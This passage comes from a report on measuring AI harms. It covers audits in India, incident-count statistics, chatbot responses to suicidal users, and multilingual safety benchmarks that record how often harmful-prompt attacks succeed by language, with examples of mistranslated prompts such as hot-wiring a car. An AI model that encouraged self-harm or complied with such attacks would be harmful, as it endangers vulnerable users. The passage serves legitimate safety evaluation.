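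The third audit, *Who Decides if AI is Fair?* (Mishra and Gorana, 2021), tested speech recognition from Amazon, Google and Microsoft on English spoken by 112 Indian students. Mishra and Gorana compared the software's output with transcripts by people they had hired. The software seemed to do much worse for rural students than for urban ones, but they then showed that this gap was not real.

The problem was in the human transcripts. Rural students made more grammatical mistakes, and the urban transcribers corrected them despite instructions not to. The software wrote down what the students actually said, so its accurate transcriptions counted as errors. After the researchers carefully revised the human transcripts, the gap between rural and urban students disappeared. An audit in a neglected place can therefore exaggerate harm if the auditor saves money on checking the transcripts.

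All three audits date from 2021. The face studies tested how well the services guessed age and gender, but not whether they could match a face to the right person, which police need when they use a service to find a suspect. Newer work includes *IndicFairFace* (2026), a balanced set of Indian faces for auditing regional bias in models that handle both images and text.

### Risks in a model and risks from its use

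In *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, Liz Orembo (2026) of the think tank Research ICT Africa argues that international safety work concentrates on the wrong stage for much of the world. She distinguishes model risks from deployment risks. Model risks come from what a system can do, such as deceiving people or helping to make a biological weapon. Deployment risks come from how a system interacts with the institutions that use it and the people it affects. Her examples include a credit-scoring system that quietly excludes informal workers and an automated welfare system with no way to appeal.

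Orembo argues that a model can pass every safety test and still cause harm in a new country, because the tests assume working courts, a data-protection authority with real powers and a press that will expose failures. She accepts that model risks deserve serious attention, but objects that the institutes that test leading models leave deployment risks largely unmeasured and that few countries in the Global South take part in their work.

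The two kinds of risk can be quite separate. In Buenos Aires, the searches for 15,000 people would have been unlawful even if the city's software had recognised every face perfectly. *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (2021) describes another risk that no test of the model would reveal. People interviewed about AI in India described automated systems that had replaced the local officials who used to sort out problems. One researcher said that when a central server stops someone's welfare payments, the community does not know what went wrong or whom to ask.

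Testing models is still valuable to people in every market because, as Mishra and Gorana warn, a fault in a widely shared model can spread to many products. They also cite an earlier audit of face-analysis services. Within a year of that audit, the developers had greatly improved the services' accuracy. A customer in Lagos could benefit from such an improvement even if the auditor had never tested the service in Nigeria.

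Some of Orembo's own examples support this reply. She reports that a United Nations scientific panel highlighted cases in which machines had translated "antibiotics" as "insecticides". A fluent speaker could find that mistake in any laboratory, and the developer could correct it for every clinic at once. It counts as a deployment risk mainly because nobody tested the language beforehand. Face++ performed poorly for women in both American and Indian photographs, so a test in either country would have revealed the problem.

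| Problem | Could a test of the model alone find it? |
|---|---|
| A translation confuses antibiotics with insecticides | Yes, if the test includes the language |
| A face service misclassifies women more often than men | Yes |
| A hospital system misses more young women | Yes, with suitable patient records |
| Only 4% of alerts about children are correct | Only with the local prevalence and alert threshold |
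| A model scores children unlike any in its training data | Only if the tester knows whom the operator will score |
| Police search for people they may not lawfully search for | No |
| Nobody can appeal against a welfare decision | No |

The reply is weakest for systems that only one government or hospital network uses. The child-welfare model's faults don't occur in other markets, so tests of leading chatbots won't find them.

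For widely sold products, the two kinds of evidence can be combined. A developer or a safety institute could measure a diagnostic tool's sensitivity and specificity once, on patients from several countries, and publish the results. A clinic in Kenya could then measure how common the disease is among its own patients, estimate what share of the tool's alarms would be correct, and check that estimate against its first few hundred cases.

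## Estimating unrecorded harm from counts and proxies

Reporters, testers and auditors do not observe most AI use, so some researchers try to estimate unrecorded harm statistically. They first need a denominator, or measure of exposure, and for most uses of AI nobody has one. Santoro considers this the most important unsolved measurement problem in AI governance. Without a denominator, a rise in reports could mean riskier systems, heavier use or better recording, and each calls for a different policy.

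Driverless cars come closest to having a good denominator, which is miles driven. Mengesha and colleagues found 537 crashes in US federal reports for 2024 and 1,021 for 2025. They estimate that the cars drove 57 million miles in the first year and 187 million in the second. Crashes per million miles therefore fell from 9.4 to 5.4, although the number of crashes nearly doubled.

Even here the mileage is partly a guess. The researchers had no industry total for all of 2025, so they divided Waymo's cumulative mileage by its estimated share of the industry. For that share they averaged two figures, Waymo's 49% of miles and its 68% of crash reports. But Waymo's share of crashes equals its share of miles only if its cars crash as often per mile as its rivals' cars do. Using 49% would give a 2025 rate of about 4.4 crashes per million miles, and using 68% would give about 7.5. Both are below 9.4,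 so the finding that the rate fell holds with either figure.

The rate of harm from deepfakes has no agreed denominator. It could be the number of fake files made, the number of people who see them, or the number of situations in which a fake could do damage. Nobody registers fake videos when they are made, and scammers do not report their failed attempts.

To estimate how many Americans lose money to deepfake investment scams, Mengesha and colleagues started with complaints to the FBI about a type of cryptocurrency fraud that often uses synthetic media. The FBI received about 42,000 in 2024 and 62,000 in 2025. Surveys suggest that only 4.8% of fraud victims complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, so the researchers multiplied by about 20, which gives 850,000 victims in 2024 and 1.24 million in 2025. The 2025 figure would be 620,000 if 10% of victims complained and 3.1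 million if 2% did. The surveys date from 2005 to 2017, so the true complaint rate for AI scams could easily differ from 4.8%. Even a perfect count of victims would not show whether scams had become more effective, because nobody knows how many people the scammers approached.

The choice of denominator also changes how large a problem looks. Santoro describes three possible denominators for AI in healthcare. The table applies them to an invented hospital where ten patients are harmed after AI-assisted care.

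| Denominator | Number | Harms per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs of AI systems, whether or not anyone reads them | 1,000,000 | 1 |
| Clinical decisions that followed an AI recommendation | 50,000 | 20 |
| Patient visits during which any AI system was running | 5,000 | 200 |

Hospitals could count the decisions in the second row if their record systems flagged them, but most systems do not. Santoro adds that such rates need to be split by race, gender and insurance status, because a good average can hide poor results for one group. Even with an accurate rate, showing that AI caused the harm would require a comparison with similar patients treated without it.

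### A precise question and two separate estimates

Mengesha and colleagues have developed a method for working with incomplete data of this kind. It compares two periods, usually consecutive years:

1. The analyst writes a "monitoring question" that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which event to count and over what period.
2. The analyst estimates the total harm in each period.
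3. The analyst estimates exposure in each period separately.
4. The analyst grades the evidence behind each estimate. The weaker grade sets the confidence in the result.
5. The analyst divides harm by exposure and classifies the two trends.

The count depends heavily on how the question is worded. Asking about teenagers who killed themselves after talking to a chatbot would turn up a handful of known cases, while asking about conversations in which a chatbot responded badly to a suicidal person covers millions.

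The evidence falls into four tiers:

| Tier | Evidence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Direct measurement by an authoritative source | Federal crash reports |
| 2 | Several partial sources combined | Miles driven by all driverless cars |
| 3 | A plausible range from experts | Used when public figures cannot support even a rough estimate |
| 4 | None good enough, so the analyst abstains | Experts disagree, or their range spans more than a factor of 100 |

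If the evidence is good enough, the harm falls into one of four classes:

| | Harm per exposure falling | Harm per exposure rising |
|---|---|---|
| **Exposure rising** | Mitigating | Escalating |
| **Exposure falling** | Receding | Concentrating |

The label "mitigating" is easy to misread because total harm can still be growing. The driverless cars have this label even though they had almost twice as many crashes as the year before.

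The researchers declined to give an estimate for three of their five cases: deepfake investment scams, AI-assisted cyberattacks on large financial firms, and wrongful arrests based on face recognition. For the arrests, they had a few documented cases a year and a total of about 60,000 searches by federal agencies. They had no way to connect the two numbers, and state and local police, who run most of the searches, do not publish a systematic count. These three cases include some of the harms that incident databases cover worst, so the method could not provide estimates for some of the harms that most need them.

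### Chatbots and self-harm

The researchers' main example is their estimate of how often chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, Americans who sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. No public source gives the number of such conversations or of poor responses, so they built both from proxies:

1. ChatGPT had 140 million weekly users in January 2024 and about 850 million in December 2025. Roughly 18% were in the United States.
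2. OpenAI's share of web traffic to the main chatbots fell to about 60% over the period. Scaling up for its rivals gives 34 million weekly American users of all chatbots at the start and 243 million at the end.
3. OpenAI reported that 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Applying that to every chatbot gives about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.
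4. The researchers inferred from OpenAI's figures that ChatGPT responded badly in 60% of such conversations until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. Applying those rates to every chatbot gives 2.4 million poor responses in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

Harm per exposure therefore fell from 60% to 33%, or to about 0.56 times its earlier level. The paper gives this calculation as "3/1.7 = 0.55". Harm grew 1.7-fold and exposure threefold, so the fraction should be 1.7/3, but the paper's answer is nearly right.

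The researchers judged that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. With those allowances, the 2025 rate could be from about 0.2 to 1.7 times the 2024 rate. The rate is much more likely to have fallen than risen, but a rise is possible.

The researchers calculated the harm figure by multiplying the exposure figure by the share of poor responses, so this calculation is wrong to treat the two as independent estimates. Dividing harm by exposure cancels out the number of conversations, along with any error in the user counts or the 0.15%. This leaves only the three response rates in step 4, weighted by how many people used chatbots in each month. The entire fall from 60% to 33% therefore comes from OpenAI's figures for successive versions of ChatGPT.

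### How far OpenAI's figures can stretch

OpenAI chose test conversations that were likely to produce bad answers, and *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) states that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". The company also counted any answer that fell short of its standards as an error, which is a broader category than encouraging self-harm or failing to discourage it.

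Tests can considerably overstate how often a chatbot fails in real use. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) compared test results with real conversations for Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support. Ash's underlying model failed on between 0.4% and 11.3% of prompts in published tests on suicide and self-harm. In 20,000 real conversations, the researchers found three in which a user mentioned self-harm and received no crisis resources, or 0.38% of the conversations flagged as possibly concerning suicide or self-harm. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the real product had a safety filter that the tests left out. Four of the six researchers work for the company that makes Ash. General-purpose chatbots may behave differently.

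If ChatGPT's real failure rates were a tenth of its test rates, the totals would be 240,000 poor responses in 2024 and 400,000 in 2025. The ratio between the two years' rates would stay at 0.56, as long as failure rates in ordinary conversations and on difficult tests fell by the same proportion. Some evidence suggests they did. Failures on OpenAI's automated test fell by about 61% between two versions of GPT-5, from 23% to 9%, and the company estimated a 65% fall in real use.

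The larger step, from the older GPT-4o model to the updated GPT-5, has weaker support. By Mengesha and colleagues' rates, poor responses fell by 87%, from 60% to 8%. But clinicians who compared the two models' answers for OpenAI found only 52% fewer undesired ones. Cutting 60% by 52% gives a rate of 29% for the last three months of 2025. The 2025 average would then be roughly 40%, and the fall since 2024 would be about a third instead of nearly half.

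OpenAI's figures also stand in for every other chatbot. By late 2025, ChatGPT accounted for about 60% of use and, by these estimates, responded badly 8% of the time. If its rivals did so 40% of the time, the overall rate would be:

**0.6 × 8% + 0.4 × 40% = 20.8%**

The 40% rate is invented, but some chatbots are much worse than others. In *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* (Brewster, Zahedivash et al., 2025), a researcher posed as a teenager in crisis in 75 conversations with 25 chatbots. General assistants responded appropriately in 83% of conversations, and companion apps, which people use for friendship or romance, did so in 22%. *Generative AI Chatbot Responses to Suicide and Self-Harm* (Kelly, Franz et al., 2026), a review of 29 studies, likewise found that leading commercial chatbots responded better than open-source models and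 many companion apps.

However, companion apps are only part of the remaining 40%. Gemini, ChatGPT's largest rival, is a general assistant that may perform about as well. Even if no rival had improved since 2024 and all still failed 60% of the time, the overall failure rate for 2025 would be about 44%. Poor responses would total about 5.3 million instead of 4 million, but the rate would still have fallen. The direction of the trend is therefore much more certain than its size, provided that OpenAI's figures are right about the direction for ChatGPT.

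Independent testing supports that direction. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that Transluce, a non-profit, simulated more than 50,000 conversations with dozens of models and found that the newest ones were far less likely to explicitly encourage suicide. Most were still too willing to help with tasks such as writing a farewell note when the user's distress should have been apparent. A newer model may suggest seeking support and supply harmful material in the same answer. Whether that answer counts as poor depends on the definition, so an analyst who changed the definition between years could create or erase a trend.

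One survey suggests that the true total could be well above the proxy estimate of 4 million poor responses in 2025, although OpenAI's difficult test cases suggest that it could be far below. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* cites the survey, in which 14.7% of 3,466 American adolescents said that a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. If that held for all of the roughly 21 million Americans aged 13 to 17, about 3 million would have had this experience. The proxy estimate, by comparison, covers people of every age and includes responses that merely failed to discourage self-harm. The survey may cover more than one year, and its result depends on what each teenager understood by "encouraged".

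### When biases cancel in a trend

Mengesha and colleagues' preference for trends over totals depends on stable biases cancelling between two periods, "assuming a fixed measurement protocol". The arithmetic shows what has to stay fixed:

**growth in records = growth in actual harm × growth in recording probability**

If the recording probability changes, the growth in records is wrong by the same factor. A fixed protocol is not enough to prevent this. An analyst can search the same database with the same rules in both years while journalists become much more interested in the subject, as in this invented example:

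| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Actual harms | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Recording probability | 1% | 3% |
| Records | 100 | 150 |

Harm has halved, but the records have risen by half.

Something similar may have happened with chatbots. Between 2024 and 2025, the AIID's matching entries grew sixfold, while the estimated number of poor responses grew 1.7-fold. If both figures are right, a poor response was about 3.6 times as likely to produce an entry in 2025 as in 2024. Several highly publicised lawsuits over suicides could explain this. But the database had very few matching entries in either year, so the calculation is only a rough illustration.

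Falling attention can also distort incident counts. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report led by an AI insurance company, compares an index of incidents involving generative AI with an index of its use. Between 2023 and 2025, the incident index grew 3.8-fold and the usage index 19-fold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. When the researchers removed each data source in turn, incidents per unit of use still fell to between 11% and 31% of the 2023 level. No single source therefore drives the result, but this check cannot detect a bias that the incident sources share. If routine failures had become a fifth as likely to be recorded, the rate could have fallen this much with no improvement in safety.

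One possible correction is to divide AI incidents by all AI news. In a conference talk, the OECD (2026) reported that incidents in its monitor were rising in number but stable as a share of all detected AI-related events, as one would expect if the press were covering AI more in general. But the number of news events is a poor measure of how much people use AI. More stories about product launches and share prices could keep the incident share stable even if reporters were finding more harm per user.

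Attention also varies between types of harm. Raza (2026) argues in *The Deepfakes We Missed* that a fake video of a head of state attracts international coverage, while scams with cloned voices and fake intimate images of private individuals mostly appear in periodic summaries from police and victim-support organisations. Research is similarly skewed, and 71% of 389 papers on detecting specific kinds of deepfake concerned videos of public figures. If all deepfakes are counted as a single category, the reported total could therefore rise or fall because reporters shifted their attention from one type to another, even if the actual number of each type stayed the same.

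### Correcting for delay and attention

Abraham and colleagues try to remove some of these distortions with methods from public health, where agencies have long worked with late and incomplete case reports. Their model has four steps:

1. It moves incidents back towards the dates when they happened and allows for recent ones that have not yet been reported. For driverless cars, the average delay was 170 days.
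2. It adjusts for exposure. For cars, the researchers used miles driven in California. For deepfakes, they used the number of "stars" that users had given eight open-source tools on GitHub, a site for sharing software, and gave older stars less weight.
3. It adjusts for public attention. For deepfakes, the researchers used the volume of Google searches for the word.
4. It assigns each month to one of six phases, which run from no evidence of the harm, through rapid expansion, to a harm that is rare and under control.

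The researchers tested the model by running it on the AIID's driverless-car incidents and comparing the phases with those from California's mandatory crash reports. The two agreed in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. This is a score of 0.06 on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect agreement). The state's reports also contained five abrupt shifts in the number of crashes, but only two of them appeared in the AIID data. The researchers conclude that neither their model nor similar ones can determine risk from such data without expert help.

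They recommend that a panel of experts interpret the incidents instead. As a demonstration, they used AIID reports to identify Waymo's first incident in California in 2016, Cruise's arrival in 2022 and its withdrawal in 2023. Two of these dates matched important shifts in the state's data. This is encouraging, but the researchers had already analysed that data, and a convincing test would use experts who had never seen it. The method also relied on knowing which few companies operated driverless cars, and no comparable list exists for people who make deepfakes.

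The adjustment for attention remains untested. The comparison with California doesn't show how well it works, because the researchers did not apply it to driverless cars, reasoning that surges in coverage after a fatal crash were brief. The adjustment could also remove too much. If a wave of deepfake fraud leads more people to search for "deepfake", adjusting for searches will remove part of the real increase in fraud.

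In the model's estimates, deepfake risk rose in March 2022 and stayed high for the next 43 months, whereas the raw counts did not surge until 2023. The finding held when the researchers varied the model's settings. But every version relied on GitHub stars, which measure software developers' interest in eight tools, not how many deepfakes people made or saw. No independent record exists to check the result against.

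### Estimating the total from two lists

Another approach, capture-recapture, needs no denominator. Biologists use it to count fish. Suppose they catch 200 fish in a lake, mark them and put them back. Later they catch another 200, and 40 of these have marks. Marked fish make up a fifth of the second catch, so they probably make up about a fifth of the lake, which would then hold about 1,000 fish. In general:

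**N = n1 × n2 / m**

Here N is the estimated total, n1 and n2 are the sizes of the two catches, and m is the number of fish in both. Epidemiologists apply the same formula to two overlapping lists of patients. Mengesha and colleagues cite a 1993 paper on the technique but do not use it to estimate AI harm. The AIID and AIM might seem suitable for it, since both are meant to record the same kind of event.

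The formula works if being on one list does not affect a case's chance of being on the other, if researchers can tell when two entries describe the same case, and if every case has a similar chance of appearing on a list. AI harms are far from meeting the last condition. Suppose there are 1,000 harms. The press could report 400 of them, and each of those has a 50% chance of entering each list. The other 600 happen where nobody recognises or reports them, so they cannot enter either list.

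| | Visible harms | Invisible harms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual number | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
| In the first list | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| In the second list | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| In both lists | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The estimate is 200 × 200 / 100 = 400, which correctly includes the 100 visible harms that both lists missed but none of the invisible ones. A researcher with 300 distinct harms on file would conclude that the lists were 75% complete, and could not tell from the lists that the true figure was 30%.

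This can happen even if the invisible harms are occasionally recorded. If each had a 1% chance of entering each list, the lists would hold about 206 harms apiece and still share about 100, so the estimate would rise only to 424.

The other two conditions are also doubtful. Because the AIID and AIM probably share many sources, a story that reaches one is more likely to reach the other. If the lists shared 150 harms instead of 100, the estimate would fall to 267, which is less than the number of visible harms. Missed matches raise the estimate. If researchers recognised only 40 of the 100 shared harms, perhaps because the two databases described them differently, the estimate would be 1,000, which is correct only by accident. AIM's duplicates and general stories about AI risk would make matching especially hard.

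Statisticians can use a third list to model how the lists depend on one another. That would help with the overlap in sources, but a third list compiled from the same newspapers would miss the same 600 harms.

The same problem can arise within a single product. In the study of Ash, clinicians reviewed conversations that a language model had flagged but the product's safety filter had missed. Clinicians never saw conversations that both missed, so the reported failure rate is a lower bound, as Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge.

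### Harm that no reweighting can recover

A more direct correction weights each record by 1 divided by its recording probability. In the invented Country B, where 1% of harms enter the database, each record would stand for 100 harms, so its 15 records would give an estimate of 1,500, which is the true number. This method requires knowing the 1%, and the result is imprecise. With only 15 records, chance variation means the true figure could be anywhere from about 800 to 2,500. The 200 records from Country A, with a weight of 5 each, would give a range of about 850 to 1,150.

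Weighting fails for a group whose recording probability is zero, because there are no records to multiply. Suppose a country has 30 recorded deepfake scams and no recorded cases of unfair credit scoring, because rejected applicants never learn that software was involved. Multiplying its records by 100 gives 3,000 scams and still no cases of unfair credit scoring. The country's total looks more complete, but the mix of harms is as distorted as before.

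An analyst can fill such a gap by assuming that the unobserved group resembles an observed one. For instance, they could apply the rate of unfair loan refusals in Portugal to a country with no records. That may be a sensible guess, but collecting more Portuguese data won't reveal whether the second country's lenders use a worse model or its applicants have thinner credit histories.

Reporting a range is more transparent than reporting a single estimate. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends Manski bounds, which widen as the unreported share grows. Suppose investigators can examine 60% of a lender's decisions and find that 10% of those were harmful. These harmful decisions make up 6% of the total. The overall rate is therefore 6% if none of the unseen decisions were harmful and 46% if all of them were. If investigators could examine only 10% of the decisions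 and found the same rate of harm among them, the range would be 1% to 91%.

An explicit assumption can narrow the range. If the unseen 40% of decisions were at most three times as likely to be harmful as the others, the overall rate would be between 6% and 18%. Readers who doubt the factor of three can substitute their own. Even this calculation is impossible with incident databases, because nobody knows how many conversations or decisions went unseen.

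## Predicting results for untested languages and automating the grading

A missing test result is easier to estimate than a missing incident because testers can check their prediction method against known results. A tester who has asked a model the same questions in 15 languages can hide the results for one language, predict them from the other 14, and measure the error. Nobody knows how many harmful conversations in Yoruba went unrecorded, so an estimate of that number can't be checked this way. Testers can also save work by using software to translate an existing test or a language model to grade the answers.

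### How the prediction works

The most thorough recent attempt, *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (Enevoldsen, Smart and colleagues, 2026), tested 35 open-weight models on the same school mathematics word problems in 15 languages. It tested 11 of the models both with and without step-by-step reasoning. The problems came from 100 templates, each used to generate 20 versions with different names and numbers. Native speakers checked the translations and adapted currencies and units. The sums are the same in every language, so harder sums cannot explain a lower score in Marathi.

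The researchers then fitted a regression that estimates a model's chance of solving a problem from five features:

- the model's size
- whether it reasons step by step before answering
- how much text the web holds in the language, measured by the number of pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web
- how much the language's grammar differs from English, on 103 features such as word order
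- how efficiently the model breaks the language into tokens, compared with other models

The regression also adjusts for each problem's difficulty and each model's ability. It predicts the log-odds of success, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of success and the chance of failure. For a model of average size that doesn't reason step by step, a tenfold drop in the number of web pages in a language lowers the log-odds by about 0.9. If such a model solves a problem 75% of the time in one language, it should solve it about 55% of the time in a language with a tenth as many pages and a similar grammar.

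Doubling a model's size helps about as much as having 15 times as much text in the language, and a model with 32 billion parameters does about as well in Marathi as one with 10 billion does in English. Larger models also have a smaller gap between languages with a lot of text and languages with little. Grammatical distance from English has a weaker effect, but larger models do not reduce it. Token efficiency made no detectable difference.

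An analyst can predict a model's score in an untested language from the language's page count, its grammatical distance, and the model's general ability, estimated from its results in other languages. The prediction assumes that nothing else about the language affects the score.

### How accurate the predictions are

Enevoldsen and colleagues left out each language in turn, refitted the regression and compared its predictions with the actual scores for 768 model-language pairs. The predicted average for a language was off by 3.2 percentage points, and the prediction for a particular model in that language by 5.98. Assuming that each model would match its average in the other languages would have given errors of roughly 9 and 10 points, respectively.

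A few real results from the new language can improve the prediction, but only if there are enough of them:

| Templates tested in the new language | Average error for the language (points) | Average error for one model in it (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.17 | 5.98 |
| 1 | 6.66 | 8.38 |
| 2 | 4.35 | 7.02 |
| 5 | 3.29 | 5.63 |
| 10 | 2.38 | 4.19 |
| 20 | 1.44 | 2.73 |

Adding only one or two templates makes the prediction worse, because any single problem may be unusually hard or easy. Adding ten templates, which produce 200 questions, reduces the error for a particular model by almost a third. Judging by the study's figures on sampling error, an estimate from ten templates alone would be off by about 5.8 points on average, so it is about as informative as the regression. Combining two independent estimates of similar quality should reduce the error by about a third.

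The averages hide some large errors. Apertus-70B, an open Swiss model, solved 23% of the problems in English, where the regression predicted 75%. Several large models also fell far short of their predicted scores in Estonian. Olmo 3.1, for example, solved 96% in English and 19% in Estonian. Formatting may explain some of the odd scores. An answer counted as wrong unless the model put it in a box as instructed, and models followed that instruction less often in some languages than in others.

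The language features explain 92% of the differences in average difficulty between languages, but only 23% of the differences in how particular models perform in particular languages. The prediction is therefore reliable enough for a researcher who wants to know whether Estonian is generally hard for language models, but not for a school in Tallinn choosing between two models.

The held-out test also provides little evidence about the languages with the least text. Its 15 languages include Icelandic and Marathi but none from sub-Saharan Africa. *LSR* (2026), a safety benchmark for West African languages, describes Igala, a Nigerian language, as having minimal representation in any established language dataset. A prediction for Igala would extend the regression far beyond the languages used to fit it.

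An earlier method, *ProxyLM* (Anugraha, Winata and colleagues, 2024), used small models' scores to predict how well two large translation models would do after further training. With one language held out, adding the best small model's scores to features of the language and the data cut the typical error from 9.2 to 4.6 points for one large model, but only from 12.9 to 10.3 for the other, on a 100-point scale of translation quality. Adding more models' scores, including each large model's own scores from before the further training, reduced the errors to 3.7 and 4.9. The method saves computing time, but it doesn't help with a language that has no test, because the small models still have to be run on a test in the held-out language.

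### Whether skill in mathematics says anything about harm

Enevoldsen and colleagues chose school arithmetic because the right answer doesn't depend on culture. They warn that a good score is not evidence that a model is generally usable in a language, let alone safe.

There is some reason to expect a model's skill in a language to be connected to its safety in that language. A model that can't follow a word problem in Marathi may also fail to notice that a Marathi request is dangerous, and a shortage of Marathi text could cause both failures. But a model that understands Marathi well can also give better instructions for a crime, while a weaker model's answers may be too useless to do much harm.

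*XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared general ability with safety, using separate sets of harmful prompts for ten countries, each in a local language and selected with help from native speakers. Models that scored better on a general-knowledge test tended to resist more of the attacks, with a correlation of −0.47 between accuracy and successful attacks. After the researchers removed each model's average and each language's average, the correlation was −0.03. More able models were therefore safer overall, but a tester who knew that a model was unusually good at Turkish, compared with its other languages, could infer almost nothing about whether it was unusually safe in Turkish.

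Low ability can even look like safety. Only 8% of the attacks on CroissantLLM, a small French-English model, succeeded, but its score on the general-knowledge test was close to chance. Choi and colleagues counted irrelevant and incoherent replies separately from refusals. They looked more closely at seven of the 27 models built for particular countries, all with attack success rates below 35%, and found that four gave more irrelevant or incoherent replies than refusals. If developers improved these models' language skills without improving their safeguards, the apparent safety could disappear.

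### Predicting safety results directly

A better approach is to predict safety results from other safety results. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models from five developers on 315 prompts in ten languages. They varied how much randomness the models used, which made 61 configurations, and collected ten answers to each prompt from each configuration.

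They analysed the answers with item response theory, which examiners use to separate a pupil's ability from the difficulty of the questions. In their version, the chance of a safe answer depends on:

**the model's robustness in the language − (the prompt's difficulty + the language's difficulty + any extra difficulty of this prompt in this language)**

When the researchers hid a whole language, the predictions had an area under the ROC curve of 0.875, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The best simple rule they tried, which used only each model's overall safety record, scored 0.701.

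This is promising, but the measure depends only on the order of the predictions. If every predicted chance of a safe answer were 20 points too high, the order would stay the same and so would the 0.875. For a hidden language, the method also has no data on how difficult the language is or which prompts become harder in it, so it has to rely on how the same prompts and models did in other languages. None of the simple rules used a prompt's failure rate in the other nine languages, and such a rule might have done nearly as well. A tester could use these predictions to decide which prompts native speakers should check first, but they would be a poor guide to how often a model will fail in the new language.

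That overall rate is hard to predict because even the direction of the gap varies. In 22 of the 61 configurations, the model failed most often in English. These included all 16 configurations of xAI's Grok models and all four of DeepSeek's. Grok gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of the English prompts and 12.3% of the Bengali ones, and a check found that failure to understand the prompt explained very little of this difference. According to *LSR*, however, a model documented as 90% safe in English may comply with 45–65% of harmful requests in West African languages. A rule that models are less safe in languages with less text would fit the *LSR* example but predict the wrong direction for Grok.

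Choi and colleagues' results do not follow the amount of text available in each language either. Attacks on ten leading models succeeded more often in Japanese (47.9%) than in Hindi (42.2%), although the web has far more text in Japanese than in Hindi. The prompts differed between countries, so this comparison is only approximate.

### Machine-translated tests

Where prediction fails, someone has to test the models, and software can translate an existing test within minutes. Enevoldsen and colleagues had language models draft their translations and native speakers correct them. For Icelandic, they also tested models on the uncorrected draft. The average scores on the two versions were not equivalent within a margin of one percentage point. The researchers therefore left out every language with an unverified translation, and they advise caution with the machine translations they released for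 about 100 languages.

One mistranslated word in a safety test can turn a dangerous request into an innocent one, even though an error of a few points may not matter to someone looking for a 20-point gap. Native speakers checked 945 of Zhang and colleagues' prompts in Chinese, Thai and Bengali and found problems in 106 (11%). In Bengali, a request to "hot-wire a car" had become a request to warm one, and in Chinese, a question about drugging someone's drink had become one about secretly drinking it. The prompts came from a widely used set that was supposed to have native translations, so using human translators does not guarantee quality.

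The Bengali question about the car produced far more answers graded unsafe than expected from the English version, presumably because nothing in it triggered a refusal. Across the whole set, though, translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in how much harder or easier a prompt became in another language. A translated test may therefore give a reasonable average but identify the wrong weaknesses.

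Accurate translations can also fit the target culture poorly. Zhang and colleagues asked native speakers about 30 perfectly translated prompts that had become unexpectedly difficult for models to handle safely. The speakers found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12 of them. One Bengali prompt asked for an American's Social Security number, which has no direct equivalent in some countries.

Like the Taiwanese cash-machine scam, some South Korean frauds are missing from translated tests because they involve *jeonse*, the large deposits that many tenants there pay instead of rent. Yet in Choi and colleagues' study, attacks on leading models succeeded about as often on average for harms specific to a country (45.3%) as for harms common to all ten countries (44.2%). The researchers had adapted the common harms too, by naming local banks and messaging apps, so the comparison doesn't show that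 plain translations would have been good enough.

Machine-translated tests could also make safety filters look better than they are. According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), developers now report filters that cover as many as 119 languages, and much of the multilingual data used to train such filters is machine-translated English. A machine-translated test would share the unnatural wording of that data and lack the slang that real users write.

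### How reliable automated judges are

Answers to translated questions still have to be graded. Zhang and colleagues had 1.9 million answers, too many for people to read, so they used GPT-5.2 as the judge. Two people checked 300 of its grades and agreed with them on whether the answer was safe 93–97% of the time. Choi and colleagues used the same judge on prompts about local harms, and native speakers from seven countries agreed with it on only 82.9% of 700 answers. A judge's accuracy on one test is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on another.

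To see whether such errors mattered, Choi and colleagues changed grades at random in 1,000 simulations, at rates based on the disagreements they had observed. The ranking of the models hardly changed. They acknowledge that this does not rule out systematic bias. Random errors partly cancel out over thousands of answers, but grading more answers does not correct a judge that consistently accepts a certain kind of harmful answer.

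Judges tend to be less reliable in low-resource languages. When Zhang and colleagues compared three judges from different developers, agreement was lowest in Javanese, at 0.66 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and highest in Korean, at 0.80. *Exploring the Multilingual NLG Evaluation Abilities of LLM-Based Evaluators* (Chang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared ten judges' scores with human scores for the same material in seven languages. The correlation with human scores was 0.77 in English and 0.67 in Telugu for Gemini 1.5 Pro, and 0.50 in English and 0.32 in Telugu for a small Llama model.

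*How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested whether LLM judges give the same verdict on the same material in 25 languages. Agreement averaged only about 0.3 on a similar scale, and neither larger models nor multilingual training directly improved it. Chang and colleagues, however, found that larger models matched human scores better, so size may make a judge more accurate without making it more consistent across languages.

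The judges in both of those studies are now old, and current ones are probably better, but they still need checking. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, from October 2026, concludes that researchers must validate both the judge and the way they instruct it in each language before using it. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* cites a study in 28 languages in which models used as judges struggled with subtle harms that depend on context, such as microaggressions. Specialised safety filters have a similar weakness, as every family of them scored highest in English on *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a benchmark for African languages.

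### How often people check the judges

Researchers often check their LLM judges, but frequently in the wrong language. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviewed 33 papers from a large archive of language-technology research. In 23 of them, researchers compared the judge with human grades or known correct answers in at least one language. Two others tested only the judge's consistency with itself, and eight made no direct check.

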